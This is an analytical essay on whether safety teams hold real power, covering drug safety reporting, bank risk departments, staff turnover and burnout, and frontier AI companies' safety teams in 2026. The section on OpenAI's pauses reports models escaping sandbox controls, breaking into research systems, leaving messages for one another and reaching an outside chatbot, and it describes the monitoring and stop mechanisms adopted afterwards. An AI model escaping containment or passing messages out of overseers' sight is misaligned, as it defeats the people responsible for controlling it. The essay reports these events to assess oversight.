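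Without such a rule, companies may make one person responsible for many countries. *Matching safety to access*, a study based partly on interviews in Kenya, reports that drug companies opposed a proposal to make each of them employ safety staff there. One interviewee was responsible for 42 African countries. A company representative said that having someone in every country was impossible. The cost could well be excessive for a firm with few sales in a small country, but one person who covers 42 countries can't know many doctors or sales staff in any of them.

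Companies also don't always follow their written safety procedures. In *Landscape analysis of pharmacovigilance and related practices among 34 vaccine manufacturers*, a survey of companies in emerging countries, 73% had a procedure for auditing their own safety work, but only 59% said they carried out such audits. Just 35% reported that a national regulator or the World Health Organization had inspected their safety system. These figures don't show how often safety officers win arguments with the marketing department, which would test their authority more directly.

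### Roche's unassessed reports

In 2012, a routine British inspection at the Swiss drug company Roche found about 80,000 reports that nobody had assessed as possible side effects. The reports came from a patient support programme that Roche sponsored in the United States. They included 15,161 reported deaths, according to Medical Xpress' *Roche probed over faulty drug-safety reporting* (2012).

Regulators cautioned that the reports did not imply that the medicines had caused the deaths, as RAPS noted. Patients in a support programme are often seriously ill, and some would have died whatever medicine they took. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, said at the time that it had no evidence of harm to patients from the failure. Roche later suggested that there had been fewer deaths, according to BioPharm International, though regulators had yet to verify this. The failure was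 still serious because, without assessing the reports, neither Roche nor the regulators could know whether they contained signs of a safety problem.

Roche said the errors were unintentional, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Regulators probe Roche over drug safety reporting* (2012). If so, the failure differs from the FDA's treatment of the Arava analysis, where managers knew what safety staff thought and kept it out of a meeting. Roche had the information but had not put it through the safety assessment, and authority over the reporting system did little good because a whole programme operated outside it.

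The inspection took place before the rule on sufficient authority took effect in July 2012, so the case does not test that rule. EU law already required a qualified person at the time of the inspection, and having one did not prevent the failure.

The legal duty had its main effect after the discovery. Regulators gave Roche until 27 June to submit a plan for assessing the outstanding cases and preventing new ones. In October, the European Medicines Agency (2012) opened an infringement procedure to investigate whether Roche had broken its safety obligations for 19 medicines. The rules allowed a fine of up to 5% of a company's yearly EU turnover. The agency later completed two inquiries, according to its *Infringement procedure against Roche*. A safety officer who wanted money for a better reporting system would have found it much easier to get after the inspectors' visit than before.

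### What a legal duty adds to a good reputation

A reputation belongs to particular people and can disappear when they leave or a new manager arrives, whereas a legal duty stays with the post. A European drug company may be able to replace a qualified person it finds annoying, but it can't lawfully keep selling medicines with the post empty. The biosafety officers at Huising's university had no such protection when managers began to hand their work to other departments.

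The law also provides for outside inspectors, who don't need the company's goodwill. A safety officer who gets on very well with colleagues may hesitate to report their mistakes, but an inspector can ask for the records without having to work with those colleagues afterwards. This safeguard depends on frequent inspections by experts. NOTUS's *The FDA Is Officially Codifying DOGE-Era Changes* reports that the FDA planned to turn its specialised field inspectors into generalists from October 2026. A generalist can check that a company has a procedure, but may find it harder to notice that the procedure misses an important source of reports.

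Penalties can make safety advice worth following even for a manager who dislikes it. In an invented example, a marketing department would have to spend €200,000 to pass on every report from a patient programme, and inspectors have a 5% chance of discovering a failure to do so. On financial grounds alone, the company should spend the money if the fine would exceed €4 million. The marketing manager may still not want to, because the €200,000 comes out of the department's budget and the fine would not. The company itself has to give the manager a reason to report, for example by making reporting part of the manager's performance targets.

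Regulators may also be reluctant to use their powers. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (2018) reports that the FDA had never fined a company for failing to complete a promised safety study, although the 2007 law allowed it to. But the number of fines is a poor measure of a regulator's influence, as is the number of refusals for a safety team.

Safety staff still rely partly on their colleagues' goodwill, which the law can't require. If a doctor mentions an odd symptom to a sales representative over lunch, no inspector will find a record of the conversation unless the representative makes one. The law can require the company to train its sales staff to report such conversations, but a representative who knows and likes the safety officer is more likely to call.

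A duty to consult is weaker still, because managers can satisfy it by listening and then doing what they had planned. The duty would be stronger if managers also had to give written reasons whenever they rejected a safety officer's recommendation, and if inspectors read those reasons. The 2008 agreement at the FDA came close, but it required a full record only of disagreements that the heads of the two offices could not settle. If every rejection had come with written reasons, auditors could have seen how often the FDA followed the safety office's advice, which the office itself could not say in 2006.

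## What do staff turnover and burnout show about a team's power?

The FDA's safety office had little say over drug decisions in the years when it went through eight directors. Outsiders often assume that high turnover and little influence go together. They can't sit in on a company's meetings or read the advice its managers rejected, but they can see who has left, and former staff may describe how exhausted they were. If people keep leaving a safety team, the company may have stopped listening to it.

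Departures and burnout are evidence about a team's power, but weaker evidence than they seem. People also leave for higher pay, because of a reorganisation, or because the job was only meant to last two years, and some powerless teams lose nobody.

### Why departures might indicate weakness

American prosecutors already consider turnover when they judge whether a company's compliance programme works, which affects whether they bring charges and what settlement they accept. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to find out whether the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". The 2017 version, quoted in FCPA Compliance Report's *Day 16 of One Month to Operationalizing Your Compliance Program* (2017), listed turnover under stature. It told prosecutors to compare the compliance team's pay, rank, resources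 and access to decision makers with those of other strategic functions. It also told them to ask about the turnover rate of compliance and control staff, but didn't mention comparing it with turnover elsewhere. A prosecutor who learns that 30% of a compliance team left last year can't tell from that figure alone whether compliance staff were unhappy or people were leaving throughout the company.

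*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives a reason to expect more departures from teams with little power. People who are dissatisfied with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice). Loyalty makes them stay and speak up for longer. A security engineer whose objections sometimes change a product has more reason to stay than one who has objected a dozen times and changed nothing.

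Hirschman also argued that the people who care most about quality may leave first, so the organisation loses its most active critics. In a safety team, those who remain may object less, and managers may then find the team easier to work with. Departures can therefore weaken a team as well as show that it is already weak. But the possibility of leaving can also give people more power, since managers have more reason to listen to a specialist who might resign and would be hard to replace.

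### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on the failure of Archegos Capital Management, a client that invested the fortune of one former hedge fund manager. The bank had financed Archegos's bets on a few companies' shares and held far too little collateral to cover the losses when the shares fell. *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, draws on more than 80 interviews.

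The bank had 94 managing directors in its risk department in 2019, and 37 of them had left by the end of March 2021. About 80% of the new managing directors were promoted internally, so the department lost a lot of experience. A smaller risk unit inside the business serving hedge funds also lost experience, a change one witness called "juniorization". Its American team shrank only from nine people to eight between January 2017 and January 2021, but it lost one of its two managing directors and two of its three vice presidents, and gained two junior associates.

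The head of that unit died in an accident in February 2020. The leaders of the business chose a replacement who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing and had never worked in risk. The new head, a managing director, had looked after Archegos as a client and remained its main contact at the bank. When the separate credit risk department urged the unit to get another $1 billion in collateral from Archegos, the unit accepted $500 million.

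The credit analyst who covered Archegos and the analyst's immediate supervisor warned that the danger was growing, but more senior risk officers did not press the point. The risk department doubled one limit on the bank's possible losses from Archegos, to $500 million, at about the time the bank lowered Archegos's credit rating. Paul, Weiss concluded that less experienced staff lacked the "know-how or gravitas" to resist pressure from the business and its clients.

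Turnover seems to have weakened the safety function here, but the turnover figure itself is ambiguous. Most of the 37 managing directors did not choose to leave, so Hirschman's account of frustrated people giving up does not explain their departure. The bank was cutting costs, and it cut the business side too. The number of managing directors in the American part of the hedge fund business fell by 54% between 2015 and 2020. The two figures cover different periods, and one counts departures while the other counts remaining posts, but there is no sign in them that the bank singled out its risk staff.

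Turnover probably also stayed high after the loss, but this time because the bank dismissed many people from both the business and the risk department over Archegos. It also began hiring experienced risk managers. Anyone who looked only at the number of departures could have mistaken this attempt to strengthen the risk department for a further decline.

The replacements are stronger evidence than the departures. The people whose risks the unit was supposed to limit chose someone from sales as its new head. That would have been a bad sign even if nobody else had left.

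### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. It had no chief risk officer for at least seven months of 2022. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), the bank opened talks about the officer's departure in early 2022. The officer stepped down on 29 April and took an advisory role that included helping find a successor. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the successor started in December and worked in New York, across the country from most of the bank's other leaders.

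The bank's condition worsened during that time. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and its managers switched to less cautious assumptions. A chief risk officer might have objected, but the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review doesn't include the vacancy among the four main causes of the failure. The bank had been breaching its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, long before the post fell empty, so the vacancy was probably more a result of the bank's neglect of risk than a cause of it.

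The officer's departure is hard to interpret. In May 2022, supervisors told SVB that its risk management fell below their expectations and that its board had not ensured that senior managers adopted risk practices suited to a bank of its size, according to a letter published by the Californian regulator DFPI (2023). SVB may have replaced its risk chief that spring because it wanted a better one, and the successor was a former bank supervisor (SVB, 2023). By that measure, SVB chose a much better replacement than Credit Suisse did.

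The long gap is harder to excuse, because SVB had started the talks itself and so had time to look for a successor before the officer stepped down. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and took no account of risk, so they presumably had little personal reason to hurry.

The Federal Reserve's account may need revising. Its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* page says that staff did the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope, and that an outside firm, Starling, is now conducting a new one. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports initial findings that a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among the Federal Reserve's supervisors contributed to the failure. These findings help explain why supervisors acted slowly, but not why SVB took so long to fill the post.

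### What burnout studies show

The World Health Organization describes burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Its signs are exhaustion, cynicism or mental distance from the job, and a feeling of achieving less. Neither exhaustion nor the feeling of achieving less necessarily means that a reviewer lacks power. Having too much work can cause exhaustion, and an overworked reviewer who does every review badly may also feel they achieve little.

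Responsible AI staff often link burnout to understaffing. Deng and colleagues cite six studies in which practitioners described taking on work outside their formal roles to keep responsible AI efforts going, which added to their workload and stress. In 11 studies, practitioners said a lack of resources had kept them from doing the work as well as they wanted. Some responsible AI positions were also insecure, so part of the turnover may come from companies cutting jobs.

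The review gathers practitioners' reports but doesn't estimate how many of them were burned out, or whether they were worse off than their colleagues in product engineering. Surveys by security vendors often lack a comparison group too. If 60% of security chiefs say they are stressed, readers can't tell whether that is unusual without a figure for other executives, such as finance chiefs.

*A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), by Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues, reports six months of fieldwork in a company's security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks on its network. The researchers traced burnout to a cycle involving skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. Managers gave less freedom to analysts they considered unskilled, so those analysts did repetitive work, learned little and gave managers no reason to trust them with more. The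 model also fitted notes from a university's security centre.

Adding more analysts would not by itself break that cycle, because the new ones could be just as restricted. But these analysts mainly lacked control over their own work, whereas a compliance officer may organise the working day freely and still fail to change any contracts. The study therefore supports a link between burnout and a lack of control over one's own work, but not directly one between burnout and a team's lack of influence over other departments. Compliance officers need a separate study, since their work differs from both network monitoring and AI development.

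### Too much work or too little power?

In 1979, the sociologist Robert Karasek used surveys of workers in the United States and Sweden to separate the effects of workload from those of control over one's work. He found the most mental strain in jobs that combined heavy demands with little freedom to decide how to meet them. Later research has supported the separate effects of demands and control more consistently than the idea that control protects people from heavy demands. A safety team could therefore burn out from workload alone, even if managers took all its advice.

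Overwork and lack of power are hard to separate in practice, because a team's workload depends partly on its power. Deng and colleagues found that leaders tended to put new staff into product and model development. A team that can't persuade leaders to adopt safeguards may also struggle to persuade them to let it hire. Overwork can also weaken a team. One director at Credit Suisse compared the bank's American credit team for hedge funds to people fighting a fire with buckets while other teams had hoses. The team was often "playing catch up" on reviews and on clients that had exceeded their limits, which gave the business more time over those limits.

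A team can burn out because its influence has grown. If product managers begin to trust a security team and bring it 60 projects a year instead of 20, each reviewer's workload will triple unless the company hires more reviewers. A manager who saw only the burnout scores might conclude that the company was ignoring the team.

A company with several safety teams could test whether workload or powerlessness contributes more to burnout. For a year, it could give some teams extra reviewers, give others a right to written reasons whenever managers reject their advice, and leave the rest unchanged. If workload is the main cause, exhaustion should fall most in the teams with extra reviewers. If powerlessness is the main cause, cynicism and the feeling of achieving nothing should fall most in the teams that get written reasons, provided managers also start taking more of their advice. The company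 should record how many reviews each team does, because a team with more power may be asked to do more.

### How many departures to expect by chance

Small teams often have alarming years for no particular reason. Take a team of ten in which each person has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. On average two people leave. The chance that four or more leave is

1 − (0.107 + 0.268 + 0.302 + 0.201) = 0.12

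where the numbers in brackets are the chances that exactly zero, one, two and three people leave. So the team loses at least four of its ten members in about 12% of years. Among twenty such teams, two or three would do so in any one year, and the chance that at least one does is 92%. Over five years, a single team has a 47% chance of at least one such year. A journalist who follows twenty companies will nearly always have a team to write about.

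A 20% rate is plausible. Credit Suisse lost 37 of 94 managing directors by the end of March 2021, which works out at about 20% a year if the count began in January 2019.

Departures are still some evidence. Suppose managers have sidelined five of the twenty teams, and staff have a 35% chance of leaving each year in those teams and a 20% chance in the other fifteen.

| | Number of teams | Expected to lose four or more in one year | Expected to do so two years running |
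|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams | 15 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Sidelined teams | 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The two-year column assumes that the teams refill every post in between. Before anyone counts departures, the chance that a given team is sidelined is 25%. After one bad year it is about 57%, and after two in a row about 84%. One bad year is therefore a reason to look more closely, and a second is fairly strong evidence that the team is sidelined, at least if sidelined teams lose people that much faster. Nobody has measured the difference, and if it is smaller, the evidence is weaker.

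Real departures also come in clusters. A popular manager may leave and take two colleagues along, or a competitor may open an office nearby and hire several people at once. Years with many departures are therefore more common than the calculation suggests, even in teams that managers listen to.

### Other reasons to leave

Better offers can empty a team whose influence hasn't changed. In an invented example, a safety engineer values the present job at 100 units a year, plus another 50 if the company acts on the engineer's most important advice. The engineer stays if

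100 + 50p > B

where p is the chance that the company acts on the advice and B is the value of the best outside offer. With an offer worth 110, the engineer stays as long as p is above 20%. With an offer worth 130, p has to be above 60%. A team with a 40% chance of getting its way keeps its staff in the first case and loses them in the second, though the company listens exactly as much as before.

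Top AI researchers can change employers for many reasons. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists pay, shares in a company that may soon go public, computing power, influence over what gets built, and status among them. These reasons apply to leading researchers in general, so a safety researcher who leaves for lack of influence may only be doing what colleagues in product research do.

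Some people leave because they disagree with the company's purpose. An engineer may win most arguments about safeguards and still decide that the company should not build the product at all. Such a departure is weak evidence of how managers treat the safety team's advice.

Planned moves are easier to identify if someone checks for them. Where internal audit serves as a training ground for future managers, auditors leave because the company wants them to, so high turnover doesn't show that anyone ignores their advice. Reorganisation can be even more misleading. When Wells Fargo moved risk staff from its divisions into its central department, the divisions would have appeared to lose most of their risk staff, although the bank was trying to strengthen the risk function.

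### Teams that nobody leaves

Low turnover is also ambiguous. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues accepted them as official dissenters, which eased the doubters' consciences and made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Officials could also justify staying by thinking that policy would be worse without them, an argument that seemed stronger as the policy got worse.

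Safety staff are especially open to this reasoning because preventing harm is their job. A drug safety scientist who thinks the company is becoming reckless may feel a greater duty to stay than one at a careful company. Turnover could then be lowest at companies where speaking up does the least good, at least until staff lose hope.

Others stay because they have stopped objecting, or because they no longer see anything to object to. Many of the privacy professionals Waldman studied shared their employers' ideas about privacy and would have had little reason to resign in protest. Staff may also stay because they have few other employers to choose from, especially in a narrow field, or because they need the job for a visa or health insurance. A stable team is a good sign if it still raises serious objections and managers still act on some of them. An observer needs the team's reviews to check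 this, because personnel records don't show it.

### Better measures

Turnover among safety staff is more informative when compared with turnover among people of similar rank and pay in the same company and years. If four of ten security engineers leave, the security team probably has no special problem if 38 of 100 product engineers also leave, but it may well have one if only ten do. The comparison should separate resignations from dismissals and moves to other departments, and cover several years because the numbers are so small.

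The reasons people give for leaving also help, but an exit interview is a poor time to ask, because someone who needs a reference will probably mention a new opportunity rather than a quarrel with a senior manager. An outsider could ask again a year later, and also find out whether the new job was in safety and whether it paid less. Someone who leaves for the same work at lower pay probably disliked something about the old employer.

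A more direct test of Hirschman's idea would use the company's records of the advice its safety staff gave. If people leave because speaking up fails, safety staff should resign more often in the months after managers overrule them than after managers accept their advice. The researcher would have to compare objections of similar seriousness, since staff who raise the hardest problems may be easier to overrule and more attractive to other employers.

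An observer can also compare the experience of people who leave with that of their replacements, and check who appointed the replacements. Credit Suisse's risk unit had only one person fewer than four years earlier, so a headcount would not have revealed how much weaker it had become. The bank could have seen this before it lost any money by listing the staff's names, previous jobs and years spent in risk.

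The length of a vacancy shows how well an organisation thinks it can manage without the post. It should be compared with vacancies in other senior posts at the same company, because a search for any senior executive can take months. It also matters who held the post's powers in the meantime. The safety function loses less power if a deputy has full authority to refuse a transaction than if a former officer has stayed on to help with the search.

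## What has happened to the safety teams at frontier AI companies?

When safety researchers leave frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, they often announce it on social media or in newspapers, and reporters obtain the internal memos. The best-documented case is OpenAI, which has broken up or merged several safety teams since 2024. But OpenAI also twice halted training of some of its most capable models in 2026 because of safety concerns, so the departures alone give a misleading picture.

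### OpenAI's teams before 2026

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat" to products (Fortune, 2024). By August, eight more safety researchers had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, a competitor.

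OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The Obsolete Newsletter described this as part of a shift away from OpenAI's original concern with safety, but Brundage said he left to publish more freely and be more independent of the industry.

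### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI next disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose six or seven members explained the company's mission to its staff and the public. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the members elsewhere and described the change as routine. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist but had left by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The team does not seem to have reviewed products, so disbanding it probably had little effect on what OpenAI could launch.

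The change in July affected many more people. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a Wired report that OpenAI had put safety and research under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety staff under a research leader.

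A merger like this could help safety staff hear about problems early, as embedding did at the software company Tuladhar and colleagues studied. It also makes one person responsible for both research progress and objections that would slow it down. Wells Fargo's divisional risk officer had a boss with no particular duty to limit risk, whereas Glaese's title includes safety. Which duty matters more will depend on what OpenAI rewards Glaese for, which the company hasn't published.

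OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarised that report and a day later added the company's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain, now described as head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

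The two accounts agree that senior staff each handle one kind of risk, and Constantin found no sign that anybody had lost a job. They differ on whether these people still form a team. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. A model might be just under the danger levels for both hacking and acting alone, and somebody has to notice that the combination is alarming. OpenAI would presumably say that this is Jain's job. Still, something seems to have changed since May, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed a head of preparedness separately from the head of safety systems. The August statement mentioned only the head of safety.

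Other senior people left around the same time. Axios' list includes Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The list gives no reasons for either departure.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

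OpenAI said an investigation found that the three people it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say which information was involved.

The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a security incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other AI companies on keeping models' behaviour open to monitoring, and the letter said he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

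Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages and the policy. It would also help to know what OpenAI does when a product engineer shares similar material with a business partner.

The researchers also said that what OpenAI told people about the dismissals had made staff more reluctant to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI is right about the breach. Colleagues don't know the details either, and anyone unsure what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. Norman and colleagues found a similar effect among internal auditors, who reported less to the people they feared.

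The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would start this work. The arrangements cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and a waiting period for people who move between OpenAI and the assessors. If staff can speak freely to the assessors, this would partly repair the damage the letter describes. OpenAI had made the promise before the dismissals, so the announcement isn't evidence that the letter changed anything.

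### A resignation over the pace of launches

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at the company and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", and he blamed the culture more than any missing rule.

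Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), but argued that this no longer works when one error could be a disaster. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that a single human mistake can't cause an accident. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

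Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working and said they tried to make good choices, but he thought the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next". Ali and colleagues heard a similar account from ethics staff, whose coworkers were friendly but whose work came second to launches. A person who writes the report on a launch also sees only part of the decision, because much of the argument may be over by the time the writing starts.

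### The work OpenAI stopped

In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the models had also used an internal software store to leave messages for one another. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, the day after the store became unstable and stopped working.

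The company immediately paused the use of its most capable models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. Then, on 7 August, it concluded that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its own scheme. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what else it stopped:

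- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- It kept its largest planned run of such training on hold while it gathered more evidence about how the models behaved.
- It left many other research tasks paused until their owners had moved them to more secure systems, and moved safety research first.

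OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. It had once promised 20% of its own computing power to its Superalignment team, which never received it, according to Fortune's sources in 2024. The comparison suggests that OpenAI has become more willing to devote computing power to controls that it runs as part of its own research than it was to give it to a separate team. It doesn't show that safety work now gets what it was promised, because the two percentages are shares of different things.

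The pause was narrower than some headlines implied. It covered only some aspects of training, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, the company told reporters in September (Fortune, 2026). By then it had also released Astra.

The second pause began on 20 September. An AI agent in training had used a gap in the network settings to send a question to a chatbot outside the company. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the task two and a half hours after that. It then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

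In August, OpenAI had announced a rule for likely breaches of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that rule applied in September, the two and a half hours it took to stop the agent was about five times the limit. The software was quick, and most of the delay came after a person had started looking. The report gives no reason for this, though the staff may have had trouble working out what the agent had done.

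OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works whether or not researchers have put a stop function into their own programs, and if the system itself fails, the models' output stops too. The work also halts automatically when the monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For any other kind of breach, someone has to order the stop.

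Constantin reports in the article on Robinson that OpenAI also shelved a launch of Astra, at about the time the September pause ended, after the model failed the company's safety tests. This is better evidence than either pause that safety teams can stop work in ordinary circumstances. Both pauses followed a breach, when safety teams tend to have the most influence, whereas a company can ignore a failed test without immediate harm.

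### Safety cases and reviews

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any major run of reinforcement learning. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence that the risk is acceptable. The paper treats that standard as an eventual goal for AI training, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

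In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model. Researchers first train and test it in isolation. Staff then use it in their ordinary work, where it can access the internet and the company's messages and source code. Finally, OpenAI releases it to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

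The review before staff begin to use a model is a useful addition because it can still change how the company trains the model, whereas Robinson's team was writing reports on products that were nearly ready to launch. But a review only restrains a company if someone can fail the model without being overruled.

Under OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The advisory group is in roughly the same position as the FDA's safety office, which had expertise and a procedure but did not make the final decision. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, so this may change.

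### Can stopping power grow while separate teams shrink?

In 2026, OpenAI probably became more able to stop its own work, while its safety teams became less separate from research. These trends are compatible because a separate team provides only some of what a company needs to stop a project. It isn't clear that the teams got smaller, since OpenAI hasn't published staff numbers and the reorganisations seem mostly to have moved people.

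Take the chance that a company stops a dangerous project as

d × r × a

where d is the chance that someone detects the danger, r is the chance that whoever detects it recommends a stop, and a is the chance that the leaders agree. Monitoring mainly raises d. Independence mainly protects r, since staff who answer to a research leader may hesitate to recommend a stop. The numbers below are invented.

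| Company | Detects the danger | Recommends a stop | Leaders agree | Project stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety team, poor monitoring | 40% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| Safety staff within research, good monitoring | 90% | 60% | 50% | 27% |
| The same, two years after the last incident | 90% | 60% | 30% | 16% |

The second company stops dangerous projects more often than the first, although its safety staff are less willing to object. It loses this advantage if its leaders become less cautious as they forget the last incident. Woods described this happening at NASA after accidents, and it is too early to tell whether OpenAI's measures will last once the events of July are forgotten.

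A company could have both good monitoring and an independent team, and in this example the two together would stop 40% of dangerous projects. The improvement in OpenAI's monitoring is therefore not a reason for the merger. To defend the merger on safety grounds, OpenAI would need to show that the merger helped staff build the monitoring or made leaders more likely to listen.

Automatic stops take effect without anyone having to recommend them or agree to them, but they work only for dangers that someone has defined in advance, such as a connection to the internet. A model that gives subtly dishonest answers doesn't trigger them, so a person has to argue that it is a problem. Automatic stops also shift power to whoever sets the thresholds and can switch them off.

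The pauses may also have helped OpenAI keep its safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit called Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. If so, people who threaten to leave can have influence even when they have little formal authority.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other companies publish less about what happens inside them. Their safety policies show who makes decisions, though the versions summarised here all date from 2025, except OpenAI's.

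| Company | Who decides on the most serious risks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a board committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils on AGI safety and on responsibility, or a compliance council at Google |
| Meta | Senior managers, after review by internal and outside experts |
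| xAI | Named "risk owners" for particular dangers; the policy is vague about who can overrule them |

None of the five companies' policies gives the final decision to a safety team that is independent of the company's leaders. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer comes closest, because the officer's job is to make sure the company follows its safety policy. In 2024 the post went to Jared Kaplan, a founder who was also the chief science officer. Like Glaese, Kaplan combined safety duties with a leading role in research. A founder can object to a launch without much fear of dismissal, but also has a large financial stake in the company.

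Anthropic has taken a different position on pauses. In February 2026 it dropped an earlier promise to stop training, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind. In August it argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, as Axios noted. OpenAI announced a pause a few days later, which Axios called a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. Anthropic's safety staff may still have as much influence as OpenAI's, because a team that gets its safeguards adopted early has less need of a pause. Anthropic also had a milder incident to respond to, in which models gained unauthorised access during tests because staff had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

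Safety staff have left Anthropic too. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned in February. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his farewell letter, which said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving. Fortune reported that another Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. That warning was about the whole industry, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats its safety staff.

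The week Sharma resigned, the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it had begun putting ads in ChatGPT. She was concerned that advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules (Tech Brew, 2026). News stories often group such resignations as an exodus over safety, though Hitzig objected to a business model and Sharma gave no specific objection.

Departures are an even poorer guide at Google DeepMind. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of its staff in Britain had contracts that kept them from joining a competitor for up to a year. A researcher who is unhappy with the company's safety decisions may stay because leaving could mean a year away from the field. There is some evidence that Google has launched models before reporting on their safety. In March 2025, it publicly released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before it published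 the model's safety report. Google said the release was experimental.

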